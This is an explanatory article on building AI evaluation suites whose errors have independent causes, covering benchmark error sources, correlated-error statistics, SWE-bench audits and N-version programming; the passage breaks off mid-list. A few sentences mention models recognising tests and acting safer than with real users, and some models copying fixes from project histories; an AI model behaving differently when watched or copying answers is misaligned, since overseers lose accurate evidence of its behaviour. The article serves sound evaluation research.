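# Designing AI evaluation suites whose measurement errors come from independent sources

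## What is measurement error in an AI evaluation, and when is it shared?

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. Most evaluations of language models use benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks or questions, called items, with a rule for scoring them. Developers and regulators often combine several benchmarks, sometimes with other measures such as human ratings, into an evaluation suite to support a claim like "this model is safe to release". The results can have important consequences. For example, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

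People use several tests because any one of them can be wrong. A second test helps if its errors have different causes from the first's. If both tests are wrong for the same reason, their results will agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The designer of a suite therefore has to know where errors come from and which sources the tests share.

### From a task to a score

In one coding benchmark item, adapted from an example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the model has to repair a program whose login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. Someone writes a description of the problem and a set of automatic tests that a correct repair must pass. The harness is the software that prompts the model, gives it tools, runs it and extracts its answer. It starts a clean copy of the program and passes the description to the model, which reads some files,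 edits them and stops.

A grader then checks the result. Here the grader is code that runs the tests and returns a pass or a fail. For an essay or a counselling conversation, it might be a human expert or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the harness may repeat the attempt several times. The benchmark's score is the average over all attempts and items, say 71%.

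Almost everyone wants to know about the construct, the ability or tendency that the designers set out to capture, rather than about that particular login page. Here the construct is skill at repairing software. Measurement error is the difference between the actual score and the score the model would get if the score reflected the construct alone. If the model scored 71% but its skill alone would have earned 66%, the error is +5 points.

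The size of the error depends on the construct the evaluation is meant to measure. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That score is decent evidence that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning, which includes much that olympiad problems don't test. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). The choice of questions introduces error only when estimating generalized accuracy, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

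### Seven places where a score can go wrong

Each step between the task and the score is an error source.

- The task can be faulty. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs done at a computer's command line, asked for a script without naming a file path, while the tests looked for the script at one particular path. As Anthropic notes, an agent could do the work properly and still fail.
- The answer key can be wrong. The error analysis in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) covers benchmarks in use for Icelandic, and its problems include factually wrong answers and very poor machine translation.
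- Benchmark tasks or answers can leak into a model's training data, which is contamination. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose author copied the items from a popular tutorial site. The top models turn out to be the ones that trained on the site, so the benchmark measures memory.
- The harness can help or hinder. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the gap between the most and least generous computing resources was 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later followed the same method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0.
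- The grader can misjudge. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), judges from three model families (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) all rated the empathy of replies above human raters, by 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.
- Sampling adds luck, both in which items the benchmark happens to contain and in which run the evaluator happens to record. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a software-repair benchmark and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.
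- The model can react to the test. A model with evaluation awareness, which recognises a test as a test, may refuse a dangerous request that it would grant to an ordinary user. Its safety score would then be too high even if everything else worked.

Several sources of error can affect the same score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce research results. A researcher at Anthropic then found ambiguous task descriptions, tasks with random outcomes that couldn't be reproduced exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". With these problems fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

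### Why more items help only with random error

It is useful to split a score into parts:

score = construct + systematic error + random error

Random error has no consistent direction. It can come from lucky guesses, an unusually hard sample of items, or an ambiguous sentence that a grader reads differently from one day to the next. Systematic error repeatedly shifts scores in the same direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the example of a language model that consistently assigns higher scores than human annotators.

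Adding items reduces the random part of the error at a known rate. If each item has an independent random error with variance v, the average over n items has variance v/n. Suppose a model passes 70% of items. The standard deviation is then about 46 points for a single pass-or-fail item, 4.6 points for the average over 100 items, 2.3 over 400 and 0.5 over 10,000. Now suppose that leaked answers also add 5 points to the model's score. The root-mean-square error, which combines both parts, is 6.8 points with 100 items, 5.5 with 400 and 5.0 with 10,000. Increasing the number of items from 100 to 10,000 removes most of the random error but does not reduce the 5-point error from the leak.

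Stanford AIMS Lab writes the same idea as an equation for the response of model i to item j:

Y_ij = λ_j θ_i + γ_j N_i + z_ij

Here θ_i is the model's standing on the construct, N_i is an irrelevant cause such as memorised text or a preference for answer A, and z_ij is specific to item j. The weights λ_j and γ_j express how strongly item j depends on the construct and on the irrelevant cause. N is dangerous because many items depend on it. A cause that affects most items behaves like a second ability and "does not average out with more items". If a cause affects only one item, as a wrong entry in an answer key does, it is part of z and behaves like noise.

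The usual statistics for reliability, meaning the consistency of a measurement, do not detect this. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a companion chapter, lengthening a benchmark from 50 items to 100 raises its reliability from 0.80 to 0.89, and lengthening it to 200 raises it to 0.94. Reliability would rise in the same way if the benchmark measured memorisation, because memorisation is also consistent.

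Larger samples can make confidence intervals more misleading. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three judge models and five prompt wordings to score matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Messing then built ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one wording, and checked how often they contained the average over all judges and wordings. The intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's scores.

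Messing's variance formula shows why, because each source of variance has its own divisor. Item variance falls with the number of items and judge variance with the number of judges, so using ten thousand items with one judge does not reduce the judge's error. The largest source of variance differs between benchmarks. On a sample of safety items from the AILuminate benchmark, terms involving the judge made up 73% of the variance of the average. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between items made up about 80%, so adding items was the right way to reduce the variance.

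An error that is systematic within one benchmark can still average out across several benchmarks if the others do not share its cause.

### How much several benchmarks are worth

Suppose k benchmarks measure the same construct. The evaluator does not know any benchmark's error on the model being tested, but expects each error to have variance s². The error correlation r measures how strongly any two of these errors move together. When r is positive and one benchmark scores the model too high, another is more likely to do so as well. Two good coding benchmarks should have highly correlated scores because coding skill drives both, but r is the correlation between only what remains of the scores after subtracting the construct.

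The variance of the sum of the k errors contains k variances, each equal to s², and k(k−1) covariances (one for every ordered pair), each equal to r s². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so

variance of the average = (1/k²)(k s² + k(k−1) r s²) = (s²/k)(1 + (k−1)r)

If r is zero, the variance of the average error is s²/k. If r is one, the variance is s², so adding benchmarks does not reduce it.

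How many fully independent benchmarks would do as well? An average of m independent ones has variance s²/m. Setting that equal to the expression above gives the effective number of measures:

m = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

As k grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. For example, with an error correlation of 0.5, a thousand benchmarks carry slightly less information than two independent ones.

If four benchmarks each have an error with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the errors are independent, the error of their average is 4/√4 = 2.0 points. If each pair of errors instead has a correlation of r = 0.5, the variance of the average is (16/4)(1 + 1.5) = 10, so its error is 3.2 points, the same as averaging 1.6 independent benchmarks. Adding more benchmarks with the same error and correlation cannot reduce the error below √(16 × 0.5) = 2.8 points, so the average of four independent benchmarks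 is more accurate than the average of any number of these correlated ones.

| Error correlation r | Error of the average, 4 benchmarks | Error of the average, 10 benchmarks | Lowest possible error | Effective number, 4 benchmarks | Ceiling on the effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 4.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

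Even a modest correlation limits how much adding benchmarks reduces the error. At r = 0.2, going from four benchmarks to ten reduces it only from 2.5 points to 2.1. In decision research, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits on their precision as "remarkably low".

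The formula assumes that all the benchmarks are equally precise and that every pair has the same correlation. The second assumption is easy to relax for a plain average, because r can be the mean correlation over all pairs. For example, if a suite contains three independent benchmarks and a renamed copy of one of them, one pair out of six has a correlation of 1 and the rest have 0. So r is 1/6, and the average of the four is only as precise as an average of 2.7 independent benchmarks. It is less precise than the average of the original three because the copied benchmark counts double. The harder problem is that nobody observes the construct directly, so r is usually an estimate or a guess.

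The same arithmetic applies inside a benchmark. Anthropic warns that if several attempts at a task fail because the test machine ran out of memory, those failures are not independent evidence about the model.

### Errors that all models share

An error can also be common to several models on one benchmark. Suppose an over-lenient grader adds 5 points to every model's score. Model A should score 66% but gets 71%, and model B should score 60% but gets 65%. The gap between them is still 6 points, so the comparison is sound. But if a model needs at least 70% to be released, model A passes when it should have failed.

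If each model's score has an error of s and the errors of two models have a correlation of q, the variance of the difference between their scores is 2s²(1−q). With s = 4 points, the difference has an error of 5.7 points when q = 0 and 1.8 points when q = 0.9. A high error correlation across models therefore makes comparisons between them more precise, but across measures it makes a suite less informative.

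Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a real case similar to the lenient grader. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited its 89 tasks and found defects in 28. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation between old and new scores was 0.958). Using the faulty version would have made little difference to someone who only wanted to know which agent was best, but it could have badly misled someone who wanted to know whether an agent had passed a threshold.

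Other errors affect some models more than others, so they do not cancel when models are compared. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, found tasks in its own benchmark that asked agents to reach a stated score but were graded on whether they exceeded it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models like Claude for following the instructions and rewarded models that ignored the stated goal. Contamination often has a similar effect, because it raises the scores of only the models that trained on the leaked items.

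Harnesses can also favour particular models. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and estimated that the match between model and harness shifts scores with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same tasks, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for task sampling and the harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

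Errors that raise all models' scores equally are also easy to miss when an evaluator estimates r by correlating errors across many models, because a correlation depends only on departures from the average. The three judges that overrated empathy could have uncorrelated errors from one reply to the next and still all score too high on average. For a claim about a threshold, r should include that shared bias.

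### From psychology to triangulation

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske addressed shared error by proposing to measure several traits by several methods each and compare the correlations in a table they called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. They were concerned about the method effect, the part of a score that comes from the measurement method rather than the trait. For example, two tests may agree partly because both are multiple-choice.

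The empirical sciences have a broader name for the remedy, triangulation. The word comes from surveying, where people have since at least the 1600s calculated distances they could not easily measure from ones they could. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines it, for research into the causes of disease, as combining several approaches whose key sources of bias differ and are assumed to be largely unrelated.

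Running several statistical methods on one dataset does not make their errors independent, because every method uses the same mismeasured variables. Different study designs can also share a bias. For example, a trial of statins and a study of people with certain gene variants can both give misleading results about cholesterol in the same way if the variants act on the same biological pathway as the drug. Similarly, two AI benchmarks with different formats can share errors if their items come from the same website.

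Lawlor and colleagues also recommend approaches whose biases should point in opposite directions. Suppose researchers ask bowel cancer patients about a past habit. If they compare the patients with healthy people, the patients may over-report the habit, which would exaggerate the risk. If they compare them with patients who have other cancers, the habit may have contributed to those cancers too, which would hide the risk. When both comparisons show a similar effect, neither bias easily explains it. This corresponds to a negative r in the variance formula. Averaging two measures with an error correlation of −0.5 gives the same precision as averaging four independent ones.

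Disagreement between measures can also be informative, but it doesn't always mean that one is biased. In one of their examples, three approaches all linked lower blood pressure to less heart disease, but the size of the effect differed. The known biases would have produced the opposite order. A better explanation was that the approaches covered different lengths of time. The trials covered about 5 years of lower blood pressure, the observational studies about 13, and the genetic study a whole life. Two benchmarks can likewise disagree because they measure somewhat different constructs.

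Triangulation has begun to appear in advice on AI evaluation. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SPHERE*, reviewed 39 systems in which people work with language models and recommended triangulating between evaluation methods. The standard that Lawlor and colleagues set also requires the evaluator to name each method's main bias and its likely direction. It is best to do this early. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) treats triangulation as mainly prospective, meaning that researchers choose complementary approaches in advance. Epidemiologists often have to assume that biases are unrelated, but AI evaluators can rerun the same items with another harness or grader and see how far the scores move.

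## Why do separately built benchmarks fail in the same way?

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro are software engineering benchmarks in which a model has to fix or extend a large program that people already use. OpenAI released the first in 2024, and the data company Scale AI released the second in 2025 with its own selection of projects. In 2026 OpenAI audited both and found some of the same faults in each, so good scores on both are not fully independent evidence of a model's ability.

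### Two benchmarks made from old code changes

Programmers on open-source projects usually describe a bug in a public report called an issue. Someone then proposes a code change, often with new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. According to the research group Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified is drawn from 500 such changes to twelve Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the change, but not the human fix or the tests. Its fix is counted as correct if the new tests pass and the old ones still pass.

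This is an easy way to get realistic tasks, but developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and the benchmark uses them to judge every possible fix. Whoever wrote the issue was also writing for colleagues, who could ask questions.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the benchmark's other 362 problems.

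In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left out. For example, one change to the code checker pylint introduced a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One change to a mathematics library fixed three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

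OpenAI also checked for contamination by giving GPT-5 fifteen turns to get details of each task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced known fixes or exact problem wording for some tasks. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected code and the line numbers where it belonged.

The two faults make each other worse. A test that requires a name missing from the task description is almost impossible for a model given only that description, but easy for one that has memorized the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unmentioned parameter, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

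OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) also takes its tasks from past code changes and grades solutions with the tests from each change. Deng and colleagues had tried to prevent both faults. To reduce contamination, they chose public projects whose licences should discourage AI companies from training on them, and bought private code from start-ups. To make the tests fairer, people rewrote the descriptions and listed the requirements and function names that the tests depended on. Without these lists, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, but the lists also specify what to build, so some of the drop may be because the task was harder without them.

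The lists were not enough. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter flagged, AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 as broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task confirmed 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the cases unsolvable for similar reasons.

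Overly strict tests and missing requirements both recurred. OpenAI also found two kinds of flaw that it had not listed for Verified: tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass them, and descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. Weak tests may be common in Verified too. The February audit could have missed them because it covered only problems that a model often failed, and a weak test makes a problem easier to pass.

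Memorised fixes were much less of a problem. OpenAI's probes in February had found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

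The best model's 80.3% corresponds to about 587 passed tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was weak tests, so at least 36 of those passes were on tasks with some other main flaw. The model may have guessed, remembered or copied what the tests required, or the engineers may have been too strict.

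### Five routes to a shared error

Verified and Pro share errors because both teams took descriptions and tests from the same kind of source. This could happen without either team copying the other's tasks. Separately built benchmarks can also come to share errors in at least four other ways.

Benchmarks can inherit items and answer keys from earlier benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, Verified is a reviewed subset of SWE-bench, so any fault the reviewers missed is in both. New versions of a benchmark have the same problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 kept 66 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and revised 20 of those 66, leaving 46 unchanged. Averaging a model's scores on the two versions would mostly count the same evidence twice.

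Benchmarks can also share annotators or a generating model. Three experts independently reviewed every candidate problem for Verified, and the 82 or so flawed problems still got through. Reviewers who follow the same instructions and see the same material can easily overlook the same thing, and they would probably do so again on a second benchmark. If one language model generates the tasks for two benchmarks, the same errors could enter both. The closest evidence, described below, comes from experiments with programs rather than benchmarks.

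Benchmarks are especially likely to share a harness, because an evaluator normally runs many of them on the same machines. Anthropic tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of attempts to fail at the strictest level and 0.5% with no limit. Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. They hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the model could solve tasks in new ways, such as by installing large software packages.

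Anthropic then ran 227 SWE-bench problems with five times the usual memory, making ten attempts at each, and the score rose by 1.54 points. This is much less than the 6-point range on Terminal-Bench, but in the same direction. An evaluator with generous resource limits would therefore tend to get higher scores on both benchmarks than one with strict limits, and the agreement between the benchmarks would not reveal the cause.

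Spending limits can matter even more. Deng and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4 at 17.6% on SWE-bench Pro with a $2 limit, and at 42.7% in their main results, which mention no such limit. OpenAI measured the rise in Pro scores from 23.3%, which matches GPT-5's score under the $2 limit, so part of that rise may come from larger budgets rather than better models.

Faults in the harness's software can also spread between benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running SWE-Bench Pro on a framework called Harbor and having to fix several problems in Harbor. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, another coding benchmark, uses Harbor's task format, so a fault in Harbor could affect both.

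A shared grader has a similar effect. Datacurve took 30 random tasks from Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and asked a judge model whether each solution worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reported that Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. DeepSWE's rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

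Suppose a model really solves 80% of tasks. With Pro's error rates, its expected score would be

0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.085 = 62.5%

A second benchmark with the same error rates would also give 62.5%, so the two would agree on a score 17.5 points too low. With DeepSWE's error rates, the score would be 79.2%.

Datacurve's comparison favours its own product. It also uses the same judge model for both benchmarks, so that model's errors would affect both sets of results. The 24% figure cannot apply to every model. If it did, even a perfect model would score only 76% on Pro, but the best model has scored 80.3%.

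### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority answer. This works well if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do.

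Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million simulated inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But several programs failed on the same input more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99% level.

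Voting still reduced failures, from about 700 inputs per million for the average program to about 40 for the average majority vote of three programs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two of three would have failed on only about 1.5 inputs per million (3 × 0.0007²).

The students did not need to copy each other for this to happen, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had set out the theory in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. If two people work separately, the probability that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

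P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If programs failed independently, there would be only the first term. The second term is positive whenever difficulty varies across inputs. For example, suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If these failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

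Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs written by different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance can be zero or negative. So two different methods can be better than two people using the same method.

The same reasoning applies to making benchmarks. In this case, an input is a piece of programming work that could become a task, and a failure is a task that scores models wrongly. The pylint change is a hard input for anyone who reuses its tests, because those tests depend on an unmentioned name. The same change would be much easier for someone who wrote new tests of what the program does.

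Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for using students and a casual development process, with too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition of the method. Their programs were also more reliable than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. Another study of eight programs had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense because test designers are likely to make the same mistakes as programmers.

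The critics also pointed to their own experiment, in which six programs had almost no identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, as seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs had done in the Knight and Leveson experiment. The critics had not tested whether failures coincided, and their 64-page specification had dictated the algorithms, which left little room for diversity. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, later reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

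The evidence favors Knight and Leveson in this argument, but their result came from one small program, and they said it might not apply to others. Two studies from 2026 help show how far it extends. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents with different models, harnesses and programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

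Most of the faulty programs mishandled the same two conditions in the specification. Both require the smallest circle enclosing three points, but many programs computed the circle through all three, which can be larger. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419, so voting handled unusual faults well but not the common one.

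*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. The calculation treats all tests of a program as equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from hard inputs.

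Changing the model reduced shared failures much more than changing the programming language or the prompt, though programs from different models still failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If changing the model also helps most when writing benchmark tasks, a team would get more varied errors by using several models than by using several prompts for one model.

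### A provenance table

Evaluators can look for shared causes before they run anything by making a provenance table, with one row for each measure and one column for each error source. Each cell records where that part of the measure comes from. The entries should be specific, because "automatic tests" would fit nearly every coding benchmark, while "tests from the original code change" identifies a cause that only some share. An entry that appears in more than one row marks a possible shared error. If nobody knows what belongs in a cell, it is safer to assume that the cause is shared.

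The table below covers four coding measures, with repeated entries in italics. DeepSWE differs most from the first two in how it was built. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are original work on 91 open-source projects, and nobody has added the solutions to those projects. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* notes that hand-written tests grade the results. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* describes each Terminal-Bench task as an instruction, a container (an isolated software environment) and a test script. The harness column gives examples from published set-ups. The one in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* blocks the network and deletes each project's later history so that models cannot look up the fix.

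| Measure | Tasks | Grader | Leaked answers | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | *Past changes to open-source code* | *Tests from the original change* | *Human fixes are public*; models remember some | Epoch AI's container, without network or later history |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | *Past changes to open-source code* | *Tests from the original change*, with added requirements | *Human fixes are public*; some models copied them | *Terminus* agent on *Harbor*, in CAIS's runs |
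| Terminal-Bench | Jobs at a command line | A test script for each task | Unknown | Several agents, including *Terminus* |
| DeepSWE | New tasks on open-source code | Hand-written tests of behaviour | Solutions not in the projects; no internet access | *Harbor* task format |

Verified and Pro have the same entries for tasks, grader and leaked answers. An evaluator who already has a Verified score would therefore learn more from DeepSWE than from Pro, at least about errors from these sources. A full table would also have columns for annotators, sampling and evaluation awareness.

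A benchmark with a different entry can still have faults. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, kimjune011 (2026) ran DeepSWE's reference solutions through the benchmark's own tests and found that four failed. These faults come from DeepSWE's own answer key and tests, so there is no obvious reason for Verified to have the same ones.

The table also doesn't show how strongly errors are correlated. Two measures may use the same grader with little harm if the grader is nearly always right. Two rows with no entries in common may still share errors, just as Knight and Leveson's programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. Statistical tests on the scores can find some of these cases.

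The harness column depends on the evaluator as well as the benchmark's makers. If one laboratory runs all four measures on its own machines with the same agent and limits, every row has the same entry in that column. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% without significantly changing the score.

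## What can correlations between benchmarks tell us about their errors?

If an evaluator runs many models on two benchmarks, the scores can be correlated because both benchmarks measure the same ability, because their errors are correlated, or for both reasons. The correlation between scores is therefore not a measure of the correlation between errors.

### The same correlation from ability or from error

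Suppose a model's scores on two benchmarks each have three parts:

X_1 = T + M + e_1

X_2 = T + M + e_2

T is the model's standing on the construct. M is a method effect that both benchmarks share, such as skill at multiple-choice tests. The last term is whatever is specific to each benchmark, including luck. If these parts are unrelated to each other, then across many models

covariance of the scores = variance of T + variance of M

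Suppose the errors of two benchmarks are M + e_1 and M + e_2, where M is the error they share and e_1 and e_2 are independent of M and of each other. The covariance of the errors is then the variance of M. If the errors are also unrelated to the ability being measured, and both benchmarks measure that ability on the same scale, the covariance of the scores is the variance of ability plus the variance of M. Someone who has only the two sets of scores can calculate this sum but cannot tell how much of it comes from each part.

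For example, if each score has a variance of 1 and the scores have a correlation of 0.6, then T and M together contribute 0.6 of each score's variance, and the specific part contributes the other 0.4. All the rows below fit those scores equally well.

| Variance from T | Variance from M | Score correlation | Error correlation r | Effective number of measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.0 |
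| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.3 |

The score correlation also depends on which models the evaluator includes. In the middle row, if the evaluator keeps only models of similar ability and the variance of T falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the score correlation drops to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, but the error correlation is still 0.33. Two benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly across a mix of small and large models but much less among the ten best, with no change in their errors.

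A low correlation is just as ambiguous, because the benchmarks may measure different constructs, be noisy, or include one with a fault. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found such a fault while preparing *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the largest study of this kind. They compared their results on 14 benchmarks with those of HELM, an older evaluation project at Stanford, using three models that both teams had tested. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of the benchmarks but 0.25 on the other four, although the tasks were the same.

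The difference came from the harness. HELM's prompts included a few solved examples, which also showed the models how to format an answer, and the new study's prompts did not. On one of the four benchmarks, Llama-2-70B gave no answer that the grader could score. On another, the prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items had two-word answers, and 47 models got all 52 wrong. Three models are far too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but the outputs showed what had gone wrong.

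### Correcting for noise

Random error makes a correlation smaller than it would otherwise be, and there is a standard correction for this, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Split each score into a consistent part, which would be the same if the evaluator repeated the measurement, and a random part. The reliability of a benchmark is the share of its score variance that comes from the consistent part. If the random parts of two benchmarks are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance, but they do increase the variances in the denominator of the correlation. Undoing this gives

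correlation of the consistent parts = observed correlation / √(reliability_1 × reliability_2)

Suppose two honesty benchmarks have an observed correlation of 0.45 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Even if the consistent parts of their scores were identical, the expected correlation would be only √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.65. Dividing the observed correlation by this maximum gives a corrected correlation of 0.45/0.65 ≈ 0.69, so the consistent parts agree fairly strongly even though the observed correlation looks weak.

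However, the correction removes only random error. A shared method effect is consistent, so it stays in the numerator and also raises the reliabilities. The corrected correlation of 0.69 could therefore reflect mostly honesty or mostly a grader tendency that affects both benchmarks.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If the 0.45 came from 53 unrelated models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.20 to 0.64. Dividing both ends by 0.65 gives an interval from 0.32 to 0.99, which assumes the reliabilities are known exactly. The true interval is wider because models come in families that behave alike. If both benchmarks ran on the same overloaded machine, their random errors may also be related, which would make the corrected correlation too high.

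### Two constructs, two methods

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix gets further because it uses more than two scores.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator measures knowledge and honesty, each with both a multiple-choice test and written answers that a judge model grades. The construct accounts for 50% of the variance of every score, the method for 30% and random error for 20%. Knowledge and honesty correlate at 0.2, and the effects of the two methods are uncorrelated. This gives the following correlations, with reliabilities on the diagonal.

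| | Knowledge, multiple choice | Honesty, multiple choice | Knowledge, judge | Honesty, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.80 | | | |
| Honesty, multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.80 | | |
| Knowledge, judge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | |
| Honesty, judge | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The matrix has four kinds of cell:

- **Same construct, same method (0.80).** These are the reliabilities, and they should be the highest numbers in the table.
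- **Same construct, different method (0.50).** These should be high, because only the construct connects the two scores. Psychologists call this convergent validity.
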